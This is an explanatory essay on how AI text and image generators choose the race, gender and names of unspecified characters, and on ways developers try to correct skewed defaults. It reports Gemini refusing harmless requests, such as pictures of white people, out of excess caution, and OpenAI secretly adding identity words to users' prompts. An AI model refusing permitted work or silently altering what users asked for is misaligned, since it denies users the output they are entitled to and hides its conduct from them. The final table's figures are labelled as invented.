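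The models were more alike in writing about lighthouses than in the names they chose. Elias appeared mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's, while Claude rarely used any of the three. But Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". 404 Media reported that a software engineer who tried "tell me a story" on Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini often got similar openings about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

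Ordinary fiction doesn't explain these choices. The name Elias appears about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched OLMo 3's public training data and found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in instruction tuning to 8.0% in preference alignment and 10.9% in the final stage.

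So fewer than 4% of the post-training stories may have shaped most of what the model writes. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. They haven't tested this. If they're right, a developer could balance the characters in its training stories and still get a skewed default, because later training might favour a small, unrepresentative subset of those stories.

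### Stating the percentages

A developer could replace the vague instruction with exact percentages. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had six models write descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions in separate requests. The prompt gave target shares for gender and race based on US census figures, and these are the results for two of the models:

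| Group | Stated target | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.5% | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% |
| Other | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All six models missed both targets by far more than could be explained by chance. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people in 1,000 attempts, although it was prompted to make one in five Hispanic.

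Models have the same weakness with plain numbers. Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models to sample from 15 standard probability distributions, one number per request, and ten of the models failed on all 15. The models did slightly better when they produced 1,000 numbers in one response, but the median model still passed on only one distribution.

Post-training again seems to be part of the cause. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that OLMo 3 gave to each digit when asked for a random one. The base model gave no digit more than 14%, while the reasoning model gave 69% to 3. Raising the temperature didn't fix the problem in the paper's other tests. The order of the options also affected the model's choice, so a prompt that lists identities to choose from could introduce a new bias.

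Forbidding the favourites works better, but it has an odd side effect. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared eight ways of reducing repeated names across 20 models and 44,782 stories. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

collision rate = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. The rate averaged 7.3% when the models named their characters freely. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect, and the rate rose in 13 of the 20 models.

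Telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names cut the collision rate to about 1.6%. But collisions among previously uncommon names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%, as the models began to overuse other names. One Gemma model began naming characters Hemlock, and Llama often used Zorvath. The share of characters in English stories whose first names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. This affects the characters' identities as well as the style of the stories, because a character called Zorvath has no recognisable family origin.

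### Asking for a balanced batch

A model can take account of earlier characters if it writes them all in one response. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) tested this with batches of 24 stories for each of 25 groups of occupations. The first prompt asked only for characters with an ethnicity and a gender, and a second asked for an equal and balanced mix.

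For the third method, the researchers counted the characters in the first batch, showed the model its own imbalance and asked it to explain the result. They then requested a new balanced batch, with that explanation included in the prompt. The table gives the share of occupation groups that ended up with exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Balance plus explanation |
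|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Twenty-four fair coin flips give exactly 12 heads only about 16% of the time, so even the plain batches were more evenly split than random choices would usually be. The models were following something like a quota, which is useful for a worksheet or a large cast.

For gender, feeding back the explanation helped Claude, but Llama did better without it. GPT-4 Turbo ended up with more women than men in 68% of the occupation groups and more men in none. The results for ethnicity were more encouraging, and the balance across combinations of ethnicity and gender improved in all three models.

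The explanations may not have caused the improvement. Unlike the second prompt, the third also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", and a bare list of the counts might have worked just as well. The idea of using a model's own criticism to improve demographic diversity goes back at least to *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models via Collective-Critiques and Self-Voting* (Lahoti et al., 2023).

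The bigger limitation is that most users want one story. A request for a single story often produced more than 800 words, but stories requested in a batch of 24 were only one to three sentences each. A developer could have the model list 24 characters and then write a full story about one of them. But *Failure to Mix* (2025), which tests whether models can follow stated probabilities, suggests that generating many answers and keeping the last one, or one taken after shuffling, may not give the right distribution either.

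### Training towards a distribution

A developer with access to the model's weights can train it towards the target. Shrestha and Srinivasan did this with template sentences that pair a gendered word with a profession. They measured the probability each model assigned to the male and female versions, then adjusted the model to bring those probabilities closer to either an even split or US labour statistics.

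For three older BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, training removed almost all of the gap from an even split and about 60% to 67% of the gap from the labour statistics. For two Llama chat models, it removed a little over half of the gap from the labour statistics. The effect carried over to professions that weren't in the training set. But the experiment didn't test story generation, and a model can rate two sentences as equally likely and still start every story with the same name.

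In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang and colleagues measured repeated responses instead. They added special tokens to the vocabulary, each standing for one attribute, such as "female". They then trained the model to give each token its target probability and to follow it with text that fits the attribute. In use, the software samples one of these tokens, and the model writes a response to match.

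When a model uses ordinary names, a character's gender can depend on how the model splits its probability among those names. If one special token determines the gender instead, training can set the odds directly.

Jiang and colleagues scored each method by its mean error, the average gap between a group's share of the responses and its target share. With a 50–50 gender target, for example, an 80–20 split has an error of 0.30. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, over six tests of gender, race and sentiment:

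| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.267 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 0.135 |
| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses | 0.333 |
| Special tokens | 0.085 |

Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error. Training on preferred and rejected responses did worse still. On the two tests with a 50–50 gender target, its error was 0.500, meaning the model gave each occupation only one gender. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement that special tokens did.

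The tests covered 39 UK and US occupations that were also used in training, so they don't show whether the method works for other occupations. Training also gives the model a single set of target proportions, but a story set in Lagos needs different proportions from one set in Leeds. However, once a token specifies the characteristic being varied, software could choose that token using a published table for the relevant place, and the model would only do the writing.

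### Drawing outside the model

The simplest reliable method is for ordinary software to choose the character's traits at random and add them to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications needing statistical guarantees require external tools. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a supplied random number into a draw from a simple distribution, so their difficulty is in generating the random number. But software can do that conversion too, without mistakes.

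The draw works like this for a story about an American engineer, using the census targets from the coat experiment. The software generates two random numbers between 0 and 1. The first decides gender, and anything below 0.505 means a woman. The second decides race, with the range from 0 to 1 divided in proportion to the targets:

| Second number | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.575 | White |
| 0.575 to 0.775 | Hispanic |
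| 0.775 to 0.901 | Black |
| 0.901 to 0.966 | Asian |
| 0.966 to 1 | Other |

If the numbers are 0.31 and 0.83, the software adds to the prompt that the engineer is a Black woman. The next user's numbers might be 0.72 and 0.12, and the software would then make the engineer a White man. Over 1,000 stories, there would be a 95% chance of getting between about 105 and 147 Black engineers. In the coat experiment, GPT-4o produced 247 Black people and Llama 4 Scout produced 11.

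Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a related method for names. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters, then suggests five sets of names and gives each set a probability. Software picks one set at random according to those probabilities and inserts the names. The method cut the collision rate by 89%. Keeping a running count of names used in earlier stories and rejecting any that had become too common raised the reduction to 95%.

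The running count gives the system a memory across separate conversations, but the procedure uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. It also probably does little for gender balance. A story with placeholders still needs pronouns, so the model has probably chosen each character's gender before the software chooses a name. The random draw has to happen before the model writes the story if it is to change who the characters are.

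### Small casts will often look skewed

Even a perfect draw leaves groups out of most short stories. If a group's share is 13%, each character has an 87% chance of belonging to some other group. The chance that a three-character story includes nobody from the group is

0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.66

So the group is missing from about 66% of stories with three characters. The chance that it is missing from ten such stories in a row is about 1.5%. A user who sees one story without the group therefore has almost no evidence of a skew, but has good reason to suspect one if the group is missing from all ten.

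Under the census targets above, about 19% of three-character stories would have an all-White cast. A developer could have the software reject those casts and draw again. Every story would then include at least one character who isn't White, but White characters would fall from 57.5% of the total to about 47.5%, which is below the target.

### When the draw contradicts the story

Drawing every attribute independently can produce characters who don't fit the setting or each other. A draw from today's US population could put a Hispanic woman in the crew of a German submarine in 1943. Image products that added diversity terms to users' prompts had this problem with historical scenes.

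If software draws race separately for two siblings using the census targets, they will belong to different groups about 61% of the time. Some siblings differ in race through adoption or remarriage, but a model that wrote most families this way would puzzle its readers.

The remedy is to record what the request states or implies before drawing any traits at random. For example, a request for a story about a midwife and her two brothers in present-day Lagos states that the midwife is a woman and her brothers are men. It also implies that she is an adult and that the three should normally share a family background. Once the software has recorded this, it can draw one religion for the family from Nigerian figures and draw disability separately for each sibling. The names come last because they have to fit the other traits. After the model has written the story, a second check looks for contradictions,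 such as a deaf brother who overhears a phone call.

A language model would probably have to do the first step, since ordinary software can't easily work out what a setting implies. That could bring back the old defaults. A model that associates engineers with men might treat "engineer" as implying a man, and the software would then never select a woman. So the check should fix an attribute only when any other value would contradict the request, not merely because one value is more common. If the setting makes a value likely but not certain, such as the midwife being Nigerian, the software should raise the odds of selecting it. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a check for fiction, and borderline cases would need human review.

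### Is a drawn identity only decoration?

A novelist might object that choosing a character's identity at random treats it as a superficial detail. Being deaf or belonging to a religious minority can shape where someone grew up, whom they trust and what they notice in a room. If a model picks one of these facts at random and adds it to a finished plot, it relabels the character without changing anything else about them.

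The objection holds for labels added at the end. It is weaker when the traits are drawn first, because the writer can then build the character around them. Real people's birthplaces and families are also accidents, and they still matter to those people's lives. The existing defaults aren't meaningful artistic choices either, since Claude named the developer Marcus Chen a hundred times without the plots requiring it.

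A randomly chosen identity doesn't have to matter to the plot, just as a character's disability can be incidental. But random choice controls only who appears. Models often add stereotyped details when a prompt identifies a character as a woman or a member of a minority, so a developer would still have to check how the stories portray their characters.

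## What happened when products added diversity automatically?

OpenAI added a version of randomized diversity to its image generator, DALL-E 2, in July 2022. A restricted group of users had been trying the generator since April, and some had complained of biased pictures. OpenAI said in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that the change would apply whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender, and that it would make the people in the pictures better reflect the diversity of the world's population.

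OpenAI reported that users in an internal evaluation became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure means little without the starting rate, which the announcement doesn't give. The increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

### Words on a sign

The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked, but users soon had a good idea. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) dates the change to 18 July and describes an experiment that Andy Baio posted the same day. Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

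The obvious explanation was that software was adding those words to the end of some prompts. Adding "black" to "a firefighter" would make DALL-E 2 draw a Black firefighter, while adding it to "a sign that spells" would make it write the word on the sign.

Other users got similar results. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign "that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK". A request for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Image generators of the time rarely produced readable text unless it was in the prompt, so the words were good evidence of a hidden addition to the prompts.

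An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system made DALL-E 2 add a particular race and gender, chosen using weights based on the world's population.

OpenAI's method is broadly the one that works best for text, a random draw made outside the model, and it had a target distribution, the world's population. But OpenAI revealed the method only after users had found the hidden words, and world population is an odd target for a picture set in one country. Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions adjusting for prompts that name a place or period.

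Most critics in 2022 thought the change did too little. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI altered the user's prompt but not the model, which still defaulted to whiteness. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy. Altering only the prompt has a practical drawback, because a rule about prompts does nothing when the prompt doesn't trigger it. Still, a user who wants a varied set of firefighters may not care whether the variety comes from the model or from added words.

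Tests of DALL-E 3, the next version, show how much can depend on the trigger. In that system, a language model first expands a short prompt into a longer description, and the image generator works from the description. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) report what happened when they asked for pictures of successful and rich people:

| Prompt | Longer description | Pictures |
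|---|---|---|
| "a group of rich people" | added the word "diverse" | slightly fewer than half of 20 showed some diversity |
| "rich people" | no mention of diversity in the typical example | generally little diversity |
| "a successful person" | no mention of ethnicity, gender or age | 20 out of 20 showed a young white man |

The word "diverse" wouldn't have helped with the successful person, since one person can't be a diverse group. To vary single characters, the system has to add a specific identity to each request, as DALL-E 2's system did.

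### Gemini's German soldiers

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black men in Nazi uniforms, female popes, and non-white founders of the United States. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people.

On Wednesday 21 February, Jack Krawczyk, who ran the product, acknowledged inaccuracies in some historical pictures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google apologizes for AI bot generating inaccurate images of 'diverse' historical figures*. In a statement the same day, Google said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world use Gemini, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here", according to AllSides' *Google pauses Gemini AI image generator after it created inaccurate historical pictures* (2024). On Thursday,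 Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an apology and an explanation. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.
- Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

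A rule that checks only for stated attributes would produce the first fault. Neither a request for a German soldier in 1943 nor a request for someone walking a dog mentions race, so the rule would treat them the same way.

The second fault, excessive caution, needs a separate repair, because a developer could fix the historical pictures completely and still have a tool that refuses to draw white people. Raghavan gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as a request that Gemini should follow exactly. A system that added diversity only when the prompt didn't state a race would have followed it. A system whose only fault was excessive caution might have refused to draw German soldiers, but it wouldn't have changed their race.

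Raghavan's post doesn't establish that Gemini used DALL-E 2's method, because "tuning" could mean training the model or adding words to prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google didn't want Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, but he didn't explain why users noticed refusals for white people in particular. Caution about race in general should have blocked requests for Black veterinarians too.

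Later figures suggest that the layer Google built on top of Imagen 2, the image model Gemini used, was responsible for the historical pictures. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports a Google test covering 140 professions, in which only 30% of the faces Imagen 2 drew looked feminine and 71% had skin in the three lightest of ten shades. Google overcorrected for this skew, as a model with those defaults would be unlikely to draw Nazi soldiers with dark skin without further instruction.

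### Meta's generator made the same mistakes

Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (1 March 2024) reported results similar to Google's from Imagine, a generator that Meta had built into Instagram and Facebook messages. Imagine drew Black popes and racially mixed groups of American founders. It drew a group of Asian women when asked for people in American colonial times, and only women in football uniforms when asked for professional American football players.

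The last two results aren't diverse. If the aim was to show a range of people, a group of only Asian women fails as badly as a group of white men. One possible cause is that software picked a single race and gender for the whole prompt, and the generator applied them to everybody in the picture. Meta didn't immediately reply to Axios, so this is a guess.

Meta may have changed its image generator within days, according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024). Meta had also blocked some words, including "Nazi" and "slave", so users couldn't make the pictures that had embarrassed Google most. But blocking words also stops a teacher from making an accurate picture of slavery.

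Meta's tool sometimes added diversity that users hadn't requested, but it was also poor at drawing mixed groups when they asked for them. A CNN reporter requested an Asian man with a white wife and got a series of East Asian couples, as Thorbecke describes in *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*. Swapping the genders didn't help.

### How Google brought people back

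Google began letting Gemini draw people again in August 2024, six months after the pause, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. Gemini now used a newer model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Gemini still wouldn't draw children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals.

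The technical report on Imagen 3 gives results from Google's 140-profession test, which used 100 pictures for each profession and software to classify people's apparent gender, age and skin tone. Compared with Imagen 2, the share of feminine faces rose from 30% to 36%, and the share of faces with the lightest skin fell from 71% to 59%. The two darkest of the ten shades made up 0.3% of faces, up from zero. Age still differed by gender, with 86% of the women and 60% of the men appearing to be under 35.

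These changes are modest. Google seems to have accepted a visible skew in ordinary pictures rather than make another heavy correction, though the report doesn't describe the decision that way.

The report gives much less evidence on historical accuracy, the problem that had led Google to switch the feature off. Red-teamers looked for historical inaccuracies, and another group of testers checked whether the model respected groups whose identity follows from history or culture. The report concludes that the model "matched user expected behavior", but it doesn't give the number of prompts or the failure rate.

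### A controlled test of the trade-off

People mostly share the failures, so viral pictures can't show how often a diversity rule makes historical images less accurate. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a systematic comparison in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They built 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a role in it. Of these, 600 tested race and 156 tested gender.

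GPT-4o generated the events and roles, then used Wikipedia passages to label which groups had taken part. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image generator, for pictures of each group. They repeated the request with either an instruction that the people should come "from diverse racial groups" or a suggestion that anyone might have held the role regardless of skin colour or race. Software detected the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories.

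One of the accuracy measures counts how many of the seven categories a picture gets right:

accuracy = (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) / 7

Suppose a picture of the American founders shows White, Black and East Asian men, and is scored on whether it correctly includes or omits each of seven groups. It correctly includes White men and omits four other groups, but it wrongly adds Black and East Asian men, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. A picture can therefore get a respectable score even though most people would call it plainly wrong.

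These are the average results for race in DALL-E 3's pictures, with the published percentages converted into numbers of groups:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Groups wrong, out of 7 | Groups beyond the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity wording | 64.9% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
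| The same, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

As expected, the diversity wording made the pictures less accurate, by a little over half a group per picture. Wan and colleagues found that racial diversity rose in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. So in about 35% of all the race cases, the wording increased diversity and reduced accuracy.

Even when the researchers added no diversity wording, DALL-E 3 got 2.5 of the seven groups wrong. Some of this error probably comes from the face-sorting software, because misreading one face in a crowd adds a group that isn't there. DALL-E 3's automatic descriptions may also have included the word "diverse" when the researchers hadn't asked for it, as they did in Baum and Villasenor's tests. But Stable Diffusion was about as inaccurate as DALL-E 3 without diversity wording, so hidden additions are unlikely to be the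 main cause. Removing a diversity rule would therefore not make an image generator a reliable guide to history.

(The gender results are less trustworthy. For one of the two additions, the published scores for the two generators are identical to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The paper's overall averages include those scores.)

The test also helps explain why hidden words cause trouble. An image generator receives a single prompt and can't distinguish the user's words from words the software added. If a user asks for racially diverse founders, perhaps for a theatre poster, a diverse picture is the right answer. But the generator also follows those words when the software adds them, and the user then gets a false picture of history they didn't ask for.

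### Looking up the facts first

The researchers' simplest fix was to have a language model reason step by step before writing the final prompt. This restored accuracy to roughly its starting level but no higher. In some cases, the language model correctly identified an event's participants as all men, then generated a plan to include women anyway because the diversity instruction was still in place.

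The proposed solution supplements the prompt with facts about who took part in the event. A system searches Wikipedia for these facts, and a language model summarises them for the image generator. With this addition, DALL-E 3 did better than it had with no diversity wording.

That is encouraging, but the test favours the method. The researchers used the same kind of Wikipedia search to decide the right answers, so a system that repeated the search had a good chance of agreeing with them even where Wikipedia was misleading. Every prompt was also historical, so the results don't show whether such a system would still draw a varied set of firefighters, the kind of result that adding diversity was meant to produce.

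Retrieving facts is one way to check the setting before assigning traits at random, and it works better for real events than for fiction. Wikipedia can help with the delegates at a peace conference, but it is less useful for a blacksmith in an invented medieval village, where the system has to judge what is plausible.

### Prejudice, bad execution or a bad kind of rule?

Many conservatives saw the Gemini episode as bias against white people. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Elon Musk was among those who called Google "woke". The commentator Aaron Ginn accused Meta of making up history for political reasons.

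The refusals are the best evidence for this reading. If a tool draws a Black family on request but refuses to draw a white one, it treats the two users unequally, and the user it refused has a fair complaint whatever the developer intended.

The historical pictures are weaker evidence of prejudice. When a model draws almost everyone as white by default, any rule that adds diversity will replace white people. A better test would have been to ask for pictures of Zulu warriors or samurai. A rule that only added diversity would have made some of them white, while a rule aimed against white people would have left them unchanged. Nobody seems to have published a count of such pictures from before the pause, and it is too late to collect one.

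Google thought the aim was sound but the execution was bad, which would make more careful engineering the solution. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Baum and Villasenor broadly agree. They think a generator should vary the people it draws when someone asks for a successful person, but that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should look like those cities.

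That view has considerable merit, since Imagen 2's defaults were skewed, but it makes the problem sound like a short list of exceptions that Google forgot. Popes and founders are easy to put on such a list, but nobody can list every case in advance. A wedding in a Punjabi village, the staff of a London hospital in 1955 and the crew of a Norwegian fishing boat each call for a different amount of variety.

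A third group blames the idea of one rule for everyone. The libertarian magazine Reason welcomed a market of chatbots and image generators with different sensibilities as the best remedy for any one product's biases. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wanted openly released models so that others could build a wide variety of specialised ones. Competition would help users who dislike a particular company's choices, but it would help less with defaults that many companies' models share.

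Another answer to the same complaint is to let users choose within a single product. In Nizam and Davis's system, the user picks a target. The software selects a group for each picture according to that target, then measures the skin tones in the finished pictures to check the result. The developer still has to choose a default for people who never open the settings.

The third reading explains the most. Google and Meta made very similar errors within weeks of each other, which is hard to attribute to one company's politics or one team's carelessness. Over the same period, DALL-E 3 gave the successful people it drew for 20 users the same race and gender. A fixed rule can be too strong for one prompt and too weak for the next. This reading doesn't explain the refusals, which were a separate fault.

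### From a chatbot's pictures to federal contracts

The episode eventually reached US government policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. The order doesn't name Gemini, but the description fits. The order attributes the errors to training that ranked diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above accuracy, and it counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI.

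The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private products. Agencies may buy a language model only if it meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and historically accurate when a user asks for facts or analysis. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

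The first principle doesn't cover an invented engineer, because a user who asks for a story isn't seeking facts. The second is harder to apply. Suppose a developer instructs its model to make half of all fictional engineers women. The order's list of DEI practices suggests that this is an ideological judgment, but its exception for judgments that users can see suggests that the developer could comply by publishing the instruction. On that reading, DALL-E 2's hidden words would have broken the rule. Aitken, whose political position was very different, had also objected to secrecy in 2022.

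The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025. Known as OMB, for Office of Management and Budget, it repeated the two principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every seller of a language model has to provide:

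- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that summarises how a system was built and tested
- resources that help people use the model
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency may ask for more, including the seller's own bias tests and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). The guidance exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB renews it. Although the policy opens with a complaint about pictures, the guidance applies fully only to text, and agencies need only use it for image generators "where practicable".

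One weakness of the order is that it restricts judgments developers build in intentionally, but skewed defaults for unspecified characters can arise unintentionally. If a model makes 95% of its engineers men because of its training data, the developer can leave that alone without violating the order. If the developer lowers the figure to 85% to match labour statistics, the change is intentional and somebody could call it ideological. Developers are therefore safer keeping whatever defaults training produces, including ones conservatives would dislike, such as making nearly every chief executive a woman.

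A defender of the order could answer that a government would intrude on writers far more by setting the correct share of women engineers in fiction than by asking sellers to disclose their choices. The order also directs OMB to avoid over-prescription and to let sellers comply in different ways. This is a good reason to prefer disclosure, but disclosure helps only if it includes the relevant facts.

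Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts too little scrutiny. The text supports both objections, because the bias tests that an agency can request are the seller's own, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only as far as practicable. They can also wait to do so until just before they extend those contracts. None of the four compulsory items has to include a count of the people a model depicts when the user hasn't specified them.

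### What developers measure now

The most informative recent card is more than a year and a half old. In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator inside GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and published its test results in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The prompts described people without stating their identity, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". Here are the results for pictures of one person:

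| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East, South-East Asian or Indian | 7% | 4% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

The new generator depicted a more varied set of people overall, mainly because more of them were Black. But the combined share of the three Asian categories fell from 7% to 4%, even though most of the world's people live in Asia.

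In the last two rows, a prompt counts as varied if even one of its 20 pictures is an exception. Even so, 54% of the prompts produced 20 pictures of the same gender. If a prompt produced women 10% of the time, there would be only about a 12% chance that all 20 pictures showed men. So for many of these prompts, the less common gender must have been very rare.

In 2022, OpenAI used world population as a target, but it later wrote that no single balance of gender or race is correct. However, its main measure of progress is entropy, which is highest when every category has the same share. Continually raising entropy therefore moves the results towards equal shares, even if nobody has chosen that as the target.

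The card also reports a test that could have caught Gemini's errors. OpenAI used prompts where the identity should not vary, such as "The founding fathers", and checked whether the pictures matched. DALL-E 3 was right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. OpenAI considers the test essentially solved, but a 3% error rate would still mean about one wrong picture in 33, which is a lot for a product with so many users. The test leaves out prompts that state an identity, such as a request for a Black George Washington, because OpenAI wants the model to follow those even when the result is historically false.

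OpenAI's two newest image cards are the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September. Both report how well the safeguards block sexual, violent, hateful and other forbidden pictures, but neither gives figures on whom the model draws when a prompt leaves identity open, or on historical accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* still lists "representation" among the areas evaluated by teams separate from the developers.

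Outsiders have partly filled the gap. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri tested the image models that Google and OpenAI offered in January 2026, both of which now have successors. Four prompts ("a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being") produced 400 pictures each from each model:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
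| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Google's model leaned heavily towards women, much as Gemini did in the text personas where it reversed real majorities. OpenAI's leaned towards men overall, but its results depended heavily on the wording. The prompt "a human being" produced a man in 99.2% of its pictures, while "someone" produced a woman in 72.5%. The difference looks like an accident of training, since no sensible policy would treat those two phrases so differently.

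Two years after Gemini drew Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms, Google's image model drew no Black people in 1,600 pictures of unspecified people. The audit can't show whether Google removed its correction and the old default returned, because it tested the models through programming interfaces, and a consumer product may alter prompts before they reach the model.

The same caution applies to OpenAI. Its own test put white people at 67% in March 2025, and the audit put them at 96.9% ten months later. The increase could be a serious step backwards, or it could come from different prompts and face-classification software. OpenAI could have shown which by repeating its 2025 test on the later models and publishing the results.

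## When should a model ask the user or take cues from them?

A model can produce a sensible mix of characters across ten thousand stories by choosing their traits at random, but it can't learn what one user wants from population statistics. A father may want a heroine with hearing aids like his daughter's. A novelist may already picture the engineer as a tired man of sixty but not have thought to mention it. Because the story belongs to the user, the obvious way to find out what they want is to ask them.

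Asking also gives the user more say in the story. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) cites Max Kreminski's idea of a "dearth of the author", in which generated text contains many decisions but little that its user meant to express. Who the main character is must be one of the larger decisions in a story, and asking lets the user make it.

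### What a question costs

If a parent types "a bedtime story about a dragon keeper" and the model replies by asking for the keeper's gender, race, nationality, age, religion and any disabilities, the parent has to answer six questions before getting a story. Many parents would have no view on most of these details. Even a single question delays the story, and if the parent answers "I don't mind", the delay was pointless because the model still needs a default.

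A question about identity, such as "What race should the dragon keeper be?", also raises a subject the user hadn't thought about and implies that the answer should change the story. The answer may well change it, since models often add stereotyped details once a prompt names an identity. An open question such as "Is there anything you'd like me to include about the main character?" avoids most of these problems. The father can mention the hearing aids, and another parent can ask for a keeper who is scared of the dark.

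### A story, 200 exercises and a persona panel

M R and colleagues treat the decision to ask as a matter of what the answer is worth:

value of a question = expected benefit of the best result after the answer − expected benefit of the best result without it

The value of a clarifying question depends on the purpose of the request. In one example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is more useful than one about the food.

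The same reasoning separates three requests for invented people. The figures below are made up, and they measure benefit only as the time that the user saves:

| Request | Chance that the default is wrong for this user | Time to put it right | Expected saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bedtime story | 10% | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| 200 maths exercises for a class | 10% | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
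| A persona panel for a product team | 50% | 16 hours | 8 hours |

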